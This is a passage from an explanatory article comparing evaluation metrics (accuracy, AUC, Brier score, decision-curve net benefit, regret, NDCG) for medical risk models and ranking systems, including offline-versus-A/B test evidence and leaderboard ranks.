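so net benefit and regret always rank models the same way at a single threshold. Other measures can rank them differently because they give weight to other thresholds.

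*Accuracy*, the share of correct classifications, equals 1 − 2R(½) when the cut-off is 50%. It gives equal weight to a missed illness and an unnecessary treatment. X is 100% accurate at that cut-off. Y never forecasts more than 47%, so it flags nobody and is 90% accurate. X therefore ranks higher on accuracy, as it does on AUC, although Y is the better model for doctors who treat at 20%.

The Brier score is twice the average regret when every c from 0 to 1 is equally likely. (Flores and colleagues omit the factor of two from their main theorem but include it in the proof, and it doesn't affect rankings.) This is like averaging over all possible prices in a prediction market. Y has the better Brier score, about 0.062 compared with 0.097 for X. X is perfect at thresholds between 30% and 60%, but it does so badly below 30% that always forecasting 10% would score better, at 0.09. The logarithmic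 score also averages regret, but it gives more weight to very low and very high thresholds.

For a calibrated model, AUC is also based on average regret:

AUC = 1 − average R / (2π(1 − π))

The average is over thresholds equal to the model's own forecasts. Y forecasts 47% for 17% of patients and 2.4% for the other 83%, so its AUC puts 17% of the weight on a threshold of 47%, 83% on a threshold of 2.4%, and none on the doctors' threshold of 20%. The statistician David Hand, who derived this result in 2009, objected that this lets a model's forecasts determine how much each kind of error matters. Those forecasts estimate how likely an illness is, not how bad it would be to miss it.

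Flores and colleagues propose averaging regret only over plausible thresholds. If doctors might reasonably treat at any threshold from 10% to 30%, the method raises any forecast below 10% to 10% and lowers any above 30% to 30%. It then computes the Brier score, subtracts the score that perfect forecasts would get after the same changes, and rescales the result. All of X's forecasts become 30%, so they no longer distinguish between patients. X's average regret is 0.18, and Y's is 0.034.

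Another test used real data about breast cancer. Doctors can offer the drug tamoxifen to women at high risk, but the threshold for "high" varies from 1.66% to 3%. Of four models, one trained with a built-in threshold of 2% had by far the worst Brier score (0.0415, compared with 0.0263 for each of the others) and the third-best AUC (0.591). But over the range from 1.66% to 3%, its regret was about 18% lower than that of the other three. A hospital choosing by AUC or the ordinary Brier score would have rejected it. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these scores, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

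Flores and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Haiku to identify which measures researchers used in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Among papers with yes-or-no classifiers, 55.8% at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, reported accuracy, as did 61.3% at FAccT, which focuses on fairness. At CHIL, a health conference, 78.8% reported AUC. Fewer than 15% of papers used measures such as the Brier score. People checked only a handful of the results, so the exact percentages may be off, but the gap is too large for a few misread papers to explain.

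### A fixed number of places

Ranking metrics are the right choice when a decision-maker must fill a fixed number of places. Suppose a clinic will treat exactly 100 of the 1,000 patients. Even without recalibration, X would fill every place with an ill patient. Y gives 170 patients the same top score, so the clinic would have to choose among them at random, and only about 47 of the 100 it chose would be ill.

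Flores and colleagues prove this in general. If K is the number of places and P the number of ill patients, the total cost is

cK + (1 − c)P − TP

K, P and c are the same for every model, so the best model is the one with the most true positives (TP). Precision among the top K is TP/K, so it ranks the models in the same order. When the number of places will vary, Flores and colleagues recommend AUC instead.

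All this assumes that filling every place is worthwhile. With 200 places, X would give 100 of them to healthy patients, and net benefit would fall from 0.1 to 0.075. All this also assumes that the patients most likely to be ill are those treatment would help most, which isn't always true.

### The dispute over decision curves

In 2017, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers argued that the Brier score doesn't show whether a medical test is useful, because it averages over thresholds that no doctor would consider. Flores and colleagues repeated their simulation with a million cases, a fifth of them positive. These are four of the eight tests:

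| Test | AUC | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% | Brier score limited to 5–20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Highly specific | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Assume everyone is ill | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Assume nobody is ill | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

The ordinary Brier score supports the criticism. It ranks the assumption that nobody is ill above the highly sensitive test, which has the highest net benefit at 5%. The limited version ranks the sensitive test first and the assumption that nobody is ill last. It still orders the middle two differently from net benefit at 5%, because assuming that everyone is ill has no net benefit by the time the threshold reaches 20%.

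In the full simulation, a test labelled "well calibrated" has a worse Brier score (0.17) than one labelled "underestimating risk" (0.15), although both have an AUC of 0.75. This looks wrong, because if the two tests rank patients in the same order, the well-calibrated one should not score worse in such a large sample.

When the threshold is known, net benefit and regret rank models the same way, so the two sides have no reason to disagree. When it isn't known, decision curves have the advantage of showing where one model becomes better than another. Y is better than X at thresholds from 2.4% to 30%, and X is better from 30% to 60%. A patient who would accept treatment only above 40% should prefer X, but a single average wouldn't show this.

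Flores and colleagues reply that people sometimes need an average, and that net benefit is hard to average meaningfully. Net benefit gives treating an ill patient a value of 1 at every threshold. But men with prostate cancer might agree on the value of survival and disagree about how bad the side effects of treatment are. A man who minds the side effects more has a higher threshold and also gains less from treatment if he is ill. Regret accounts for this by giving his treatment a value of 1 − c, where c is his threshold. That value is 0.95 at a threshold of 5% and 0.8 at 20%.

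Their argument is convincing for patients who differ mainly in how they feel about the treatment. It is weaker for patients who differ in how much they fear the disease, because the method assumes, as Flores and colleagues acknowledge, that the loss from an untreated illness is the same for everyone. A hospital that has to choose one model for all its patients will probably need some average, but a doctor advising one patient can read the answer from the curve.

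Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, use net benefit averaged over several thresholds to train a model, not only to evaluate it afterward.

### When language models rank options

People often ask a language model for a list of options. NDCG, a common score for such lists, penalizes mistakes near the top more heavily. If only one option is useful, moving it from first place to second lowers the score from 1 to 0.63. Moving it from ninth to tenth lowers the score by 0.012, about a thirtieth as much.

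Giving partial credit for ranking the best option second is reasonable if the user considers several options on the list, but less so if the user takes the first. Suppose two models rank peach, pear and apple for a farmer, and we score them with the 2022 revenues from the DeLLMa fruit problems, in which peach earned the most. One model ranks pear first and peach second, and the other ranks apple first and peach second. If only the best fruit has a gain, both lists get an nDCG of 0.63. But a farmer who plants the first fruit on the list would lose 5% of the best possible revenue by planting pear and 53% by planting apple.

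Using revenue as the gain puts the lists in the right order, with scores of 0.99 and 0.86. But the second list still looks far better than it is for this farmer, because NDCG also gives credit for the fruits the farmer won't plant. NDCG also doesn't show whether any option is worth taking. A perfect ranking of seven falling shares scores 1, even if the investor should have kept the money in cash.

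The score also depends on how the options were chosen. Some tests guarantee that the right answer is among them. Wang (2026), in *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking*, removed that guarantee from a test of product recommendations. An ordinary search program first chose up to 100 products, and a language model then ranked them. On three Amazon datasets, NDCG at 10 fell by 92% to 95%.

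Much of this drop occurred because the candidates often didn't include the product the customer went on to choose. For films, they included it only 2.95% of the time, so no reordering of the 100 candidates could score above 0.0295 on average. No language model did significantly better than collaborative filtering, a standard method that uses the choices of similar customers. For films, this is weak evidence, because only about 15 of the 500 customers Wang tested could have received a score above zero.

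### From offline scores to real use

Companies usually test new rankings offline, on records of past behaviour, before running an *A/B test*, which randomly assigns real users to the old or new version and compares what the two groups do.

Gaydhani, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Ranking Across Retrieval Channels*, did both for product searches at the US retailer Target. Their model was a set of decision trees, not a language model. The two-week A/B test compared three new versions with the existing system.

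| Version | Offline NDCG at 8 | Change in click rate | Change in purchase rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 0.662 | – | – |
| Learned ranking | 0.717 | +0.26% | +1.28% |
| Adding past customer behaviour | 0.780 | +1.52% | +2.38% |
| Also giving purchases more weight | 0.799 | +1.46% | +2.85% |

The offline scores put the versions in the same order as the purchase rates, so offline gains can carry over. The scores were less reliable for clicks. The last version had the best offline score, but it reduced clicks by more than 2% on the less common searches that make up two-thirds of traffic. Purchases on those searches still rose, so whether the change was an improvement depends on whether the company cares more about clicks or purchases. The difference in purchases between the last two versions could also be chance, since the researchers designed the test to detect effects of about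 1%.

In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) found a similar conflict in a test with 26.5 million impressions at the German online shop OTTO. Their offline measure was how often the top 20 recommendations included the product a customer clicked next. When this measure rose by 1%, the click rate rose by about 0.9%, but the share of clicks that led to a purchase fell by 0.2%. Total sales still increased. They had varied how much one model favoured clicks over purchases, so a better model might improve both.

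Studies with language models are also mixed. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Netflix ranker built on a language model significantly improved both offline and online measures. *SAGE* (2026) describes a test of job alerts in which NDCG at 10, based on a model judge's ratings, rose by 8.43% but the number of daily users rose by only 0.12%. The two percentages measure different things, and many people would have visited the site whatever the alerts contained, but nobody could have predicted the second figure from the first.

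*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares five offline benchmarks with A/B results for 20 versions of a model that suggests code edits. Some benchmark scores tracked particular online results, such as how often programmers dismissed a suggestion. But the researchers say their findings do not amount to "a validated offline ranking of online performance".

A/B tests can also pick the wrong version, and *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, 2026) shows that they can do so more often than offline tests. An offline test scores every version on the same data, which makes real differences easier to detect. An A/B test shows each version to different users, and chance differences between the groups can make the worse version look better. Konishi's method uses the offline approach within the A/B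 test and needed half as much data for the same error rate. This reduces the effect of chance, but an offline test can still measure the wrong thing precisely.

### Ranks on a leaderboard

A leaderboard ranking shows which model scored higher but not by how much. In Prophet Arena, GPT-5 and GPT-4o were 15 places apart, but their Brier scores differed by 0.014. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 were eight places apart, and their scores differed by 0.105. Like exact match on the best option, a rank does not distinguish near misses from large errors. If the top two medical models have net benefits of 0.058 and 0.057, choosing the second means the equivalent of one fewer ill patient treated per 1,000 patients. If the second model's net benefit is 0.020, it means the equivalent of 38 fewer.
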